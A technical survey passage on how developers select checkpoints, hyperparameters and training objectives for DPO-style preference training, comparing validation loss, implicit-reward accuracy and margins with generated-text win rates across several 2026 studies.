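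In these runs, the loss predicted win rate no better than implicit-reward accuracy did, and both predicted it poorly. Noise explains some of this, since a win rate on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, which weakens any correlation with it. But the same noisy win rates followed the KL curve closely, so noise can't explain all of it. The result is also compatible with the early agreement that Chen and colleagues found, because Rafailov and colleagues plotted checkpoints from before and after the peak together, and opposite trends on either side of the peak can cancel out.

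### The chosen reward as a warning sign

Another internal measure did better in one study of an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for customer-service tasks. Each of the 161 preference pairs consisted of the agent's two actions at the point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged.

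Across 16 DPO configurations, the agent's results improved when the average implicit reward of the chosen actions stayed positive. The best configuration raised the average task score from 0.338 to 0.355. When the average reward turned negative, the agent lost abilities it had before training (catastrophic forgetting), even though the margins were larger. Choosing the configuration with the largest margin would therefore have selected a damaged agent.

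This can't be a general rule. In the summarisation experiments, the average implicit reward of the chosen responses was negative in the best policies, and win rate initially improved as that average fell. The difference may come from the source of the pairs. Tang's chosen actions are the agent's own successful actions, so the policy can make them more likely by taking probability from its failures. Tang also tested the agent on the tasks that supplied the training pairs, and used only 16 configurations of one model.

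### Stopping at the lowest validation loss

Many developers stop training when validation loss is lowest, which works well for ordinary classifiers. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested this habit on DPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data and combines them so that a response is likely only if every policy gives it a high probability. For comparison, they trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback and measured win rate against the starting model after every epoch.

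With DPO, every starting model's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The epoch with the lowest validation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to accompany higher win rates. The experiments used only one seed and one value of $\beta$, but the models are newer and larger than those of Chen and colleagues, and the dataset is different.

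Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping cannot fix DPO's problems, because validation loss is a poor guide and monitoring win rate during training is impossible. Their own experiments contradict the second claim. After each epoch, they generated answers to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts and judged them with Llama 3 70B on their own hardware. For an 8B model, this took about 30 minutes on one type of GPU and 75 minutes on another, while an epoch of training took 3.6 hours. Evaluation therefore adds roughly a seventh to a third to the training time. These times are for PEPO's combined policies, and a single DPO policy generates text faster.

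A better objection is that one evaluation per epoch is too few if win rate can peak within the first quarter of an epoch. Four evaluations per epoch would take 2 hours on the faster GPU, more than half the training time. Using only 200 of the prompts would cut this to about half an hour but double the standard error of each win rate.

The computation needed to evaluate checkpoints is a more serious obstacle for agents. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that each candidate checkpoint has to run the full agent on four benchmarks, and it evaluated only four checkpoints per supervised run. Validation loss was lowest near step 600 in all three runs for which the study compares the curves. Two of those runs had their best accuracy at the last checkpoint, step 1,396, and stopping at the lowest loss would have lowered their accuracy by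 0.4 and 0.7 points. A developer might reasonably accept so small a drop to avoid the extra evaluations. For its DPO runs, the study saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose by accuracy on a development set instead of by loss.

### Choosing by generated text

A small set of prompts can be enough when the developer knows what to measure. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO to write hospital summaries with fewer claims that contradict the patient's records. They chose the checkpoint and $\beta$ using only 48 development prompts. For each candidate, a second model checked every claim in the summaries, and the candidate with the lowest rate of contradicted claims won, provided that it also met three conditions:

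- at least 80% of its summaries passed a quality check;
- its summaries were at least 95% as long as the original model's, on average;
- they contained at most 0.5 fewer checkable claims, on average.

The last two conditions exclude policies that make fewer errors simply by writing less.

On the 48 development prompts, the chosen checkpoint had a contradiction rate of 1.6%, compared with 10.4% for the original model. The improvement also held on new patients, where the rates were 1.9% and 10.7%. But the model that checked for contradictions had also created the preference pairs. When GPT-4o did the checking, the rates were 6.4% and 11.6%, a fall of about 5 percentage points instead of 9. The study did not test whether selecting by validation loss would have given a worse checkpoint.

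As with accuracy, the best-scoring checkpoint's result is partly luck. If five checkpoints are equally good and their measured win rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest win rate will overstate its true value by about 2 points on average. Testing all five on the same prompts reduces the effect, because they share much of the error. Barla and colleagues report each method at its best epoch on the same prompts they used to find that epoch, so their headline win rates are probably inflated.

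Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoided the problem by choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and testing them on another. They studied supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, but their comparison of selection rules is the most careful. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy. One rule kept the checkpoint whose generated answers were most often correct. Another, which needs no answer key, kept the checkpoint that agreed most often with the majority answer across all checkpoints. The table gives the differences in test accuracy, in points, with 95% confidence intervals in the last column.

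| Training data | Rule | Compared with lowest validation loss | Compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60 runs) | Correct answers | +0.71 | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) |
| | Agreement | +0.85 | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) |
| | Lowest validation loss | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |
| Common sense (12 runs) | Correct answers | +1.05 | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| | Agreement | +1.08 | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
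| | Lowest validation loss | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Both rules based on generated answers beat validation loss, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Larger validation sets helped a little. When checkpoints were chosen by correct answers, going from 32 questions to about 300 improved results by 0.32 points in mathematics, and going from 32 to 1,024 improved them by 0.87 points in common sense.

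When a DPO run over-optimises, its last checkpoint can be far worse than its best, so checking generated text can improve the choice of checkpoint much more than it did in these supervised runs. In a run that hasn't over-optimised, such as the 6.9B model trained with IPO, the last checkpoint may be as good as any. A developer can tell which case applies by evaluating only an early, a middle and the last checkpoint.

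## Choosing hyperparameters for one method

Checkpoints from one run share a value of $\beta$, but the candidates in a hyperparameter search usually do not, so their validation losses, and many logged margins, are on different scales. The largest test of an internal measure under these conditions is the DPO study by Mahadik and colleagues, which covers validation loss in detail and accuracy briefly. It does not test the mean margin, so the evidence on that measure comes from smaller experiments.

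### How $\beta$ changes the loss

Because the DPO loss depends on $\beta$ times the margin, the same policy has a different loss at each value of $\beta$. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403* shows this with two pairs whose margins are 1.0 and 1.5 nats:

| $\beta$ | Loss | Logged margin | Implicit-reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.662 | 0.0625 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.633 | 0.125 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.431 | 0.625 | 100% |

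The log-probabilities are the same in all three rows, so the accuracy and the mean margin in nats (1.25) do not change.

In a real search, each value of $\beta$ produces a different policy. The losses of these policies are not directly comparable, because real runs stop well short of the optimum, where the margin is inversely proportional to $\beta$ and $\beta$ cancels out of the loss. For example, if two runs both reach a margin of 10 nats on a pair, the loss is 0.64 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.51 with $\beta = 0.04$, although the policies are equally good on that pair. If both had the pair wrong by 10 nats, the losses would be 0.74 and 0.91.

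### Seventy settings and eleven benchmarks

Mahadik and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3 base models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then ran DPO on each model for one epoch per combination of learning rate and $\beta$, using about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public Ai2 dataset. They tested the same nine core combinations at every size, with learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ and $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Extra combinations brought the total to 70.

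They measured validation loss on 1,300 held-out pairs and scored each model on eleven benchmarks. Four of these test chat quality: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating based on comparisons with a pool of other models. The other seven, which they call static, use fixed answers or rules to test science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following. A Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters judged the chat responses, and Gemma 4 31B judged them again as a check.

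This evaluation took a lot of compute, but its share of the total fell as the models grew. At 0.6B, evaluation took 410 GPU-hours and training took 234. At 14B, evaluation took 614 and training took 2,809, even though the evaluation used two judges and covered every saved checkpoint.

Benchmark scores have different units, so Mahadik and colleagues standardise them before combining them. If $x_{i,b}$ is the score of setting $i$ on benchmark $b$, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of that benchmark's scores across settings, then

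$$Z_i = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\frac{x_{i,b}-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

where $G$ is a group of benchmarks. This combined score takes the place of a single external score in the regret formula. Here is an invented example with three settings and two benchmarks:

| Setting | Validation loss | Elo | AlpacaEval 2 | Combined score $Z$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 1000 | 20% | −1.15 | 1 |
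| B | 0.50 | 1050 | 26% | +0.48 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.56 | 1150 | 23% | +0.67 | 0 |

A developer who chooses the setting with the lowest loss gets setting B, with a regret of 0.10. The regret would be (1150 − 1050)/(1150 − 1000), or 0.67, if only Elo mattered, and zero if only AlpacaEval 2 mattered.

### Choosing the lowest validation loss

In the real experiment, the setting with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven, which is no better than picking at random. At the 0.6B model size, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat results. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between lower loss and better scores was 0.10 for the static benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 for all eleven.

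A choice with a regret of 0.62 would lose about 183 Elo points on the 295-point range at 4B, roughly the whole gain from DPO at that size.

The scale problem explains only part of this. Mahadik and colleagues also ranked learning rates within each value of $\beta$, where losses are comparable. The table shows the rank correlations with the combined score on all eleven benchmarks, for both loss and implicit-reward accuracy.

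| Model size | Lower loss, all settings | Lower loss, within each $\beta$ | Higher accuracy, within each $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Holding $\beta$ fixed helped a lot at 14B but made things worse at 0.6B. Each value of $\beta$ was tested with only a few learning rates, so the correlation for each value is rough.

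Validation loss did better in an earlier search by the same team. For each model size, an optimiser proposed 20 settings in sequence, aiming for the lowest validation loss. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks, 0.39 on chat and 0.21 on all, and at 4B and 14B it was the best setting for static benchmarks. These regrets are not directly comparable with those from the grids, because the runs started from differently fine-tuned models. The search also allowed $\beta$ up to 1, compared with 0.08 in the grids. A wider range may include some very bad settings, which reduce the normalised regret of every other setting. Validation loss was still weak on chat, where the setting with the lowest loss ranked 16th out of 18 at 1.7B.

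### Accuracy and margin across settings

Validation loss differs from both accuracy and mean margin, so its failure does not show whether those would work. The only direct evidence on this from Mahadik and colleagues is the accuracy column in the table. Accuracy ranks learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models and poorly for the other three.

This accuracy is measured on the training pairs, which larger updates probably fit better. The best learning rate on all benchmarks was at or near the top of the range for the two smallest models, and near the bottom at 14B. A measure that rises with the learning rate would therefore look very good on small models and fail on large ones. The correlations also compare learning rates only within each $\beta$, so they do not show whether accuracy can help a developer choose $\beta$.

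A policy can also achieve good accuracy by learning a superficial feature such as length. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well the length of a model's own responses predicted their implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in smaller models, and in models that stayed closer to the reference model. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so a policy that mainly prefers length can rank many held-out pairs correctly. Adding a length penalty to the loss did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

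For the margin, *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) swept $\beta$, training three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1 for 200 steps each. It measured abilities with 14 probes, each comparing the model's per-token log-probabilities for a right and a wrong answer. For LLaMA 2, the correlation between the final margin and the logic score was −0.91, so settings with larger margins tended to do worse at logic. For Mistral, the correlation was +0.27 for logic, but −0.70 for formatting and −0.64 for questions containing a negation.

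The largest margin in the Mistral sweep was 8.3, at $\beta = 0.1$. That setting had the lowest score of the 13 on negation, tied for the lowest on formatting, and had a regret of 0.67 on logic. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model has to solve in its own words, peaked at $\beta = 0.02$, where the margin was 5.0.

Several things weaken this evidence:

- Three probes make up the logic score, and they are fixed texts, so they are themselves internal measures.
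- Mistral's logic score was positive at only three of the 13 settings, and never above 0.16. Across five seeds at $\beta = 0.006$, the standard deviation was about 0.13, so the differences between neighbouring settings may be luck.
- If the logged margins include the factor $\beta$, as those of Hugging Face's library do, part of their variation is only a change of units.

Pollanen interprets the GSM8K result as a benchmark improving while reasoning declines. But the logic score at $\beta = 0.02$ was −0.02, which is nearly zero, and the model's solutions to mathematics problems are arguably better evidence of reasoning than three probes.

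### The sign of the chosen reward

The 16 DPO configurations in Tang's study of a customer-service agent covered four values of $\beta$ (0.05 to 0.20), three learning rates and four run lengths. The study gives the internal measures for three of them:

| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen implicit reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best of the 16 |
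| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Lost abilities in airline and retail tasks |

Of these three configurations, the one with the highest margin and accuracy was the most damaged, and the best one had the lowest margin. The accuracies hardly differ, and even if Tang had computed them on all 161 pairs, each would have a standard error of about 2 points.

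Tang therefore considers the sign of the average chosen reward more informative than margin or accuracy. The sign has a practical advantage in a hyperparameter search because it is the same whether or not the code multiplies rewards by $\beta$. But selecting policies by sign would have ruled out the best ones in the summarisation experiments.

The evidence that the best configuration improved the agent is weaker than the evidence that the others damaged it. With this configuration, the agent did better on 40 airline and retail tasks and worse on 25 than it had before DPO. If each change were equally likely to be better or worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Tang also chose this configuration for its score on the same tasks, which weakens the evidence further.

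### SimPO's target margin

In SimPO, the hyperparameter $\gamma$, the required lead, directly sets a target for the margin. The gradient on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the per-token margin. For a pair with $\Delta = 1$, this is 0.27 when $\gamma = 0$ and 0.65 when $\gamma = 1.6$, so a larger $\gamma$ produces much larger gradients on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

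Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with different values of $\gamma$, and measured accuracy on held-out pairs and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They computed accuracy with SimPO's own score, so it is per-token ranking accuracy. As $\gamma$ increased, accuracy rose, while the win rate rose and then fell. Larger values also made the chosen responses less likely on average, which they believe helps at first but eventually damages the model's writing.

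A target margin clearly helped this model, raising its win rate from 16.8% with $\gamma = 0$ to 21.5% with the tuned value of 1.6. Tuning mattered much less for a Mistral model that had already been instruction-tuned, which had a win rate of 30.9% at $\gamma = 0$ and 32.1% at the tuned value of 0.3. These two tuned values are the largest and smallest in the search. If accuracy also rises with $\gamma$ for the instruction-tuned model, a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked 1.6 for both models, even though the instruction-tuned model's tuned value was 0.3.

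The best $\beta$ also varied. A smaller $\beta$ gave the base Mistral model a higher win rate, even though the model moved further from its reference model. In some other settings, such as with an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, a $\beta$ as large as 10 worked better. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be useful.

The best setting can also depend on the benchmark. AlphaDPO, a related method from Wu and colleagues, adapts the margin to each pair, and $\alpha$ controls the adaptation. As $\alpha$ increased, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but the style-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard rose and then fell.

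*ξ-DPO* (2026) tries to avoid most of this tuning. It rescales SimPO's reward gap so that $\beta$ cancels and the gap always lies between −1 and 1. Developers then set a single target, $\xi$, by looking at the distribution of gaps before training. This differs from using margins to choose between finished models, because the margins only supply a starting value and developers can still check the result on generated text.

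### What predicted the best setting

In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, the external measures ranked the settings much more consistently than validation loss did. The table gives rank correlations between orderings of the settings. The last column compares scores on all eleven benchmarks after 600 steps, about 30% of training, with scores at the end.

| Model size | Between chat benchmarks | Between static benchmarks | Between the two judges, chat | 30% of training and the end |
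|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Every pair of chat benchmarks agreed at least somewhat at every size. The static benchmarks often disagreed because they test different abilities, and a setting that helps with one can hurt another. Because the chat benchmarks agree more, a developer's choice of settings depends less on which of them they use. The chat benchmarks could still measure quality incorrectly if they share a bias, such as one toward long answers.

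The two judges agreed closely on the combined chat score for every model above 0.6B. They agreed less on individual benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.45 for MT-Bench at 14B, which is a reason to average several benchmarks. At 0.6B they ranked the settings differently, perhaps because the responses were too similar in quality to separate. Tuning on a very small model is therefore a poor substitute for tuning on a larger one.

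One benchmark can still be an outlier. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with the other three chat benchmarks (−0.17 to −0.42), although those three correlated with one another at 0.87 or higher. They suspect the cause is the format of AlpacaEval's judge, which answers with a single token and gives no reasons, but they did not test this.

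Choosing settings from partial runs can avoid much of the training. At 4B, the setting that scored best after 600 steps was also the best at the end. With Llama models, choosing after about 20% of training picked the eventual best setting at 3B and 8B and had a regret of 0.145 at 1B. However, no single stopping point was reliable. In an UltraFeedback run, the chat ranking for the 1.7B model after 20% of training had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, compared with 0.72 after 30%. Early scores are therefore better for discarding weak settings, as in a staged search, than for picking the winner.

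Mahadik and colleagues also used their data to simulate several automatic search methods. With enough time for about 16 full runs, a method that predicts the quality of untried settings from completed runs beat random search in all four versions of the simulation. With time for only about two runs, no method did detectably better than random search.

The best setting also depends on the goal. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the static benchmarks and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat. Averaging all eleven benchmarks hides this difference and gives most of the weight to the static ones, which make up seven of the eleven.

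Each setting was trained with one seed, so the order of settings with close results may be due to chance. Many of the best settings were at the edge of the grid. The best $\beta$ on all benchmarks was 0.01 at every size, which was the lowest value in the grid, so the true optimum may be lower.

### Borrowing settings from another model or dataset

Developers often skip the search and reuse published settings. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by applying the best of the nine core settings for one model size to another size. The best setting for the 0.6B model was also the best for the 1.7B model, but it had a regret of 0.997 on the 4B model. Settings did not always transfer well between similar sizes either. The 4B model's best setting had a regret of 0.22 on the 8B model, while the 8B model's best setting had a regret of 0.03 on the 4B model. Settings also did not transfer reliably between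 model families. The rankings of the settings for Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size had a correlation of 0.67 for the smallest pair, but −0.67 and −0.40 for the two larger pairs.

Changing the preference data was at least as disruptive. They trained the same fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and applied the best settings from Dolci-Instruct-DPO:

| Model size | Regret on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
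| 0.6B | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst of the nine on the other. UltraFeedback has less than a quarter as many pairs as the other dataset, so runs on it had 469 steps instead of 2,031. A higher learning rate may partly make up for the shorter training, which would explain why the highest of the three learning rates was best on UltraFeedback at every model size.

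## Choosing between offline training objectives

After tuning each method, a developer still has to choose between them. Validation loss can't be used to compare them, because DPO, IPO and SimPO each define the loss as a different function of the log-probabilities. Preference accuracy is a percentage for every method, so it looks like a fairer basis for comparison.

Two studies from late 2026 found conflicting evidence on choosing a method by its preference accuracy. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) compared eight methods, and those with higher accuracy mostly did better on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions that a program can check. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 training runs, and those with higher accuracy mostly produced worse text. Neither study supports choosing a method by its mean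 margin.

### Why margins grow differently under different losses

Xu and colleagues derive how the margin grows during training for a policy with only two possible responses to a prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. Suppose that the reference model gives both the same probability, so that $\Delta$ is also the implicit-reward margin. Gradient descent changes $\Delta$ in proportion to the slope of the loss. For DPO, in suitable units of time $t$,

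$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

The rate falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Substituting $u = e^{\beta\Delta}$ gives $du/dt = \beta^2 u/(1+u)$, whose solution is

$$u + \log u = \beta^2 t + C$$

where $C$ depends on the starting margin. When $t$ is large, $\log u$ is negligible beside $u$, so $u \approx \beta^2 t$ and

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t)$$

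The margin grows without limit, but more and more slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, each doubling of training time eventually adds about 7 nats to the margin.

The IPO loss on a pair is $(\tau\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $\tau$ is a hyperparameter. The same step gives

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} = \tau - 2\tau^2\Delta, \qquad \Delta(t) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\left(1 - e^{-2\tau^2 t}\right)$$

for a policy that starts at zero. The margin stops changing at $1/(2\tau)$, and a policy that overshoots comes back. With $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, the two methods start out almost together:

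| Time $t$ | DPO margin (nats) | IPO margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 272 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 839 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 15,241 | 50 | 5.0 |

By the last row, DPO's margin is ten times IPO's, entirely because the two loss functions have different shapes.

The same contrast appears in real training runs. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, DPO's margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while IPO's oscillated around 5. Across seven models from five families, DPO's final margins ranged from 204 to 1,540, while IPO's ranged from 0.5 to 7.2.

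The theory is much less reliable about how fast the margin grows. Matching the observed margins required replacing $\beta$ with a fitted value, $\beta/4.4$ in the small experiment. Even then, a margin of 1,540 would require $e^{\beta\Delta}$ to be about $10^{15}$, which is hard to reconcile with logarithmic growth over 2,000 steps. DPO's margin also depends heavily on the random seed. After 1,000 steps, it was 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 with four different seeds. The difference between two DPO runs could therefore be larger than the difference between DPO and another method.

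Wrong labels also limit DPO's margin. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the margin settles at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, the same limit that Chen and colleagues derived for disagreement between raters. IPO's margin settles at $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$. With 10% of the labels wrong and $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, the limits are 22 nats for DPO and 4 for IPO. When Xu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, DPO's final margin fell from 1,041 to 97, so a change in the data alone can change the margin tenfold.

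SimPO has no ceiling on the reward margin either. TPO-S adds one to SimPO through label smoothing, which trains the policy as if a small share of labels were wrong. Raising the smoothing from 1% to 20% lowered the final margin from 1,605 to 341, but the best accuracy in each run stayed between 49% and 52%.

### Eight methods scored by accuracy and IFEval

Xu and colleagues trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using five seeds for each method. Their preference accuracy is ranking accuracy, measured on held-out pairs with the policy's own log-probabilities. The methods include TPO-S and TPO-H, both their own, and cDPO, which is DPO with label smoothing. Each cell gives accuracy, then IFEval score, in per cent.

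| Method | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPO-S | 55.2 / 66.8 | 59.4 / 61.4 | 58.2 / 76.5 |
| SimPO | 51.2 / 66.5 | 54.6 / 60.9 | 60.2 / 73.9 |
| TPO-H | 47.8 / 66.4 | 53.4 / 60.8 | 51.2 / 76.1 |
| KTO | 46.8 / 64.2 | 52.0 / 60.4 | 52.8 / 72.2 |
| DPO | 45.4 / 65.1 | 47.0 / 60.6 | 55.2 / 71.9 |
| cDPO | 45.2 / 64.1 | 45.6 / 59.8 | 46.0 / 70.6 |
| IPO | 43.4 / 64.2 | 42.8 / 59.7 | 45.2 / 70.3 |
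| ORPO | 42.4 / 52.6 | 41.8 / 51.2 | 43.0 / 49.5 |

The rank correlations between accuracy and IFEval score, calculated from these averages, are 0.92 for the DeepSeek model, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.79 for Ministral. ORPO comes last on both measures, narrowly on accuracy and by a wide gap on IFEval, but leaving it out lowers the correlations only to 0.88, 0.96 and 0.68. A developer who chose by accuracy would have picked TPO-S for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and TPO-S also had the highest IFEval score for both.

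For Ministral, SimPO had the highest preference accuracy, but TPO-S had the highest IFEval score, 2.6 points above SimPO's. The normalised regret of choosing SimPO is only 0.10, but this understates the loss because ORPO's very low score widens the scale. Without ORPO, the regret is 0.42. The three methods with the lowest accuracy also had the three lowest IFEval scores, but among the other five the rank correlation between accuracy and IFEval is just 0.10. Xu and colleagues also report that KTO led on chat, so a different method led on each of the three measures.

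The size of a gain in preference accuracy did not predict the size of the gain in IFEval score. Switching from SimPO to TPO-S raised accuracy by 4.0 points for the DeepSeek model and 4.8 for Qwen, but raised their IFEval scores by only 0.3 and 0.5. For Ministral, accuracy fell by 2.0 points while the IFEval score rose by 2.6.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. SimPO's 2-point accuracy lead on Ministral is about 1.9 standard errors, based on the spread between seeds. The test set also seems to have been small. Every UltraFeedback accuracy is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if five seeds were each tested on 100 pairs. In that case, a 2-point lead would mean getting two more pairs right out of 100. TPO-S's lead over SimPO on IFEval was statistically clear for Ministral (p = 0.013), borderline for Qwen (p = 0.047) and not significant for the DeepSeek model (p = 0.36).

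The methods differed much less in accuracy when Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat data, as is more usual. All seven methods then scored between 49.0% and 49.6% on the DeepSeek model, so choosing the highest scorer would have been close to choosing at random. On Ministral they scored between 47.0% and 51.2%, and the methods without a reference model still did best. There are no IFEval scores for these runs.

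The mean margin was a worse predictor than preference accuracy when Xu and colleagues compared it with results on a harder test. Its correlation with accuracy on AIME, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, was about 0.13. AIME accuracy peaked at moderate margins of about 10 to 30 and then declined. This is weak evidence about margins in general, because the models solved so few problems. DPO and a method of their own both scored about 12%, or three to four problems, and every method scored 0% in another of their experiments. They also say that their theory does not cover predicting the quality of generated text from the margin alone.

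### Seventeen runs in which better ranking went with worse text

Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback in 17 ways, including DPO, SimPO and a per-token ranking loss, which is SimPO without its target margin. They measured accuracy by log-probability per token. For the external measure, they generated one response from each trained policy to each of 300 held-out prompts and used two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, to compare it with a response from the starting model.

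Higher accuracy went with lower win rates, with a rank correlation of −0.78 for Skywork and −0.79 for ArmoRM. The next table shows some of these runs, followed by runs from other starting models. The standard budget is three passes over about 15,700 pairs, and the triple budget is nine passes. "All weights" means training could change the whole model. The other runs trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter).

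| Method | Starting model | Budget | Accuracy | Win rate, Skywork | Win rate, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Llama 2 7B | Standard | 63% | 68% | 67% |
| DPO | Llama 2 7B | Triple | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Per-token ranking | Llama 2 7B | Standard | 68% | 25% | 6% |
| SimPO | Llama 2 7B | Standard | 67% | 7% | 3% |
| SimPO | Llama 2 7B | Triple | 73% | 6% | 4% |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama 2 7B | Standard | 70% | 10% | 6% |
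| SimPO, all weights | Llama 2 7B | Triple | 76% | 7% | 4% |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 78% | 13% | 14% |
| SimPO, all weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Triple | 79% | 3% | 5% |
| SimPO, all weights | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Standard | 67% | 63% | 65% |
| SimPO, all weights | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | Triple | 75% | 34% | 33% |

Before preference training, preference accuracy was 60% for Llama 2, 61% for Llama 3.1 and 62% for the fine-tuned model. DPO barely raised these accuracies, yet its responses beat the starting model's about two-thirds of the time. A developer choosing among the 17 Llama 2 runs by accuracy would have picked a SimPO run with 76% accuracy and a regret of 0.98 on Skywork's win rate.

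The correlation comes mostly from the difference between two groups of runs. Six runs had accuracies of 63–66% and won at least 52% of comparisons according to Skywork. The other eleven had accuracies of 67–76% and won at most 26%. Among those eleven, the rank correlation calculated from the published, rounded figures is only about −0.28. The study is therefore strong evidence that damaged models can have high accuracy, but much weaker evidence that each extra point of accuracy makes a model worse.

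The study's design also limits how far the result applies. All 17 runs started from a model without instruction tuning, which developers rarely do, and Li and colleagues advise using the win rates only to compare runs. Most settings had one seed. The judges were reward models, which have their own biases, and their win rates for one run were 24% and 45%. With 300 prompts, a win rate of 68% has a standard error of about 2.7 points. An error of that size can't explain the 60-point gap between DPO and SimPO, but it makes the order of the DPO runs unreliable.

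Another internal measure correlated positively with the win rates. Training moves probability away from the tokens of rejected responses, and Li and colleagues calculated the share of it that went to the starting model's ten most likely tokens. This share had a correlation of +0.74 with Skywork's win rates and +0.87 with ArmoRM's. It was 77–80% for DPO and at most 10% for SimPO when training started from Llama 2. For the fine-tuned Llama 3 model, both the share (from 67% to 46%) and the win rate fell with the longer training. Calculating the share requires no generated text, but the correlations come from the same 17 runs.

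### A shift that both responses share

The loss of quality began in the final hidden states, from which a language model computes the score of each possible next token. Li and colleagues compared the hidden states $h_t$ of the trained policy with those of the starting model at each of the $T$ positions in a response and averaged the differences:

$$\bar b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(h_t - h_t^{\text{base}}\right)$$

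This average, which they call the common-mode offset, was almost the same for every response, so training had moved all the hidden states in roughly one direction. In six runs, the offsets of individual rejected responses had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with their overall average (1 means the same direction), and the offsets for chosen and rejected responses had similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

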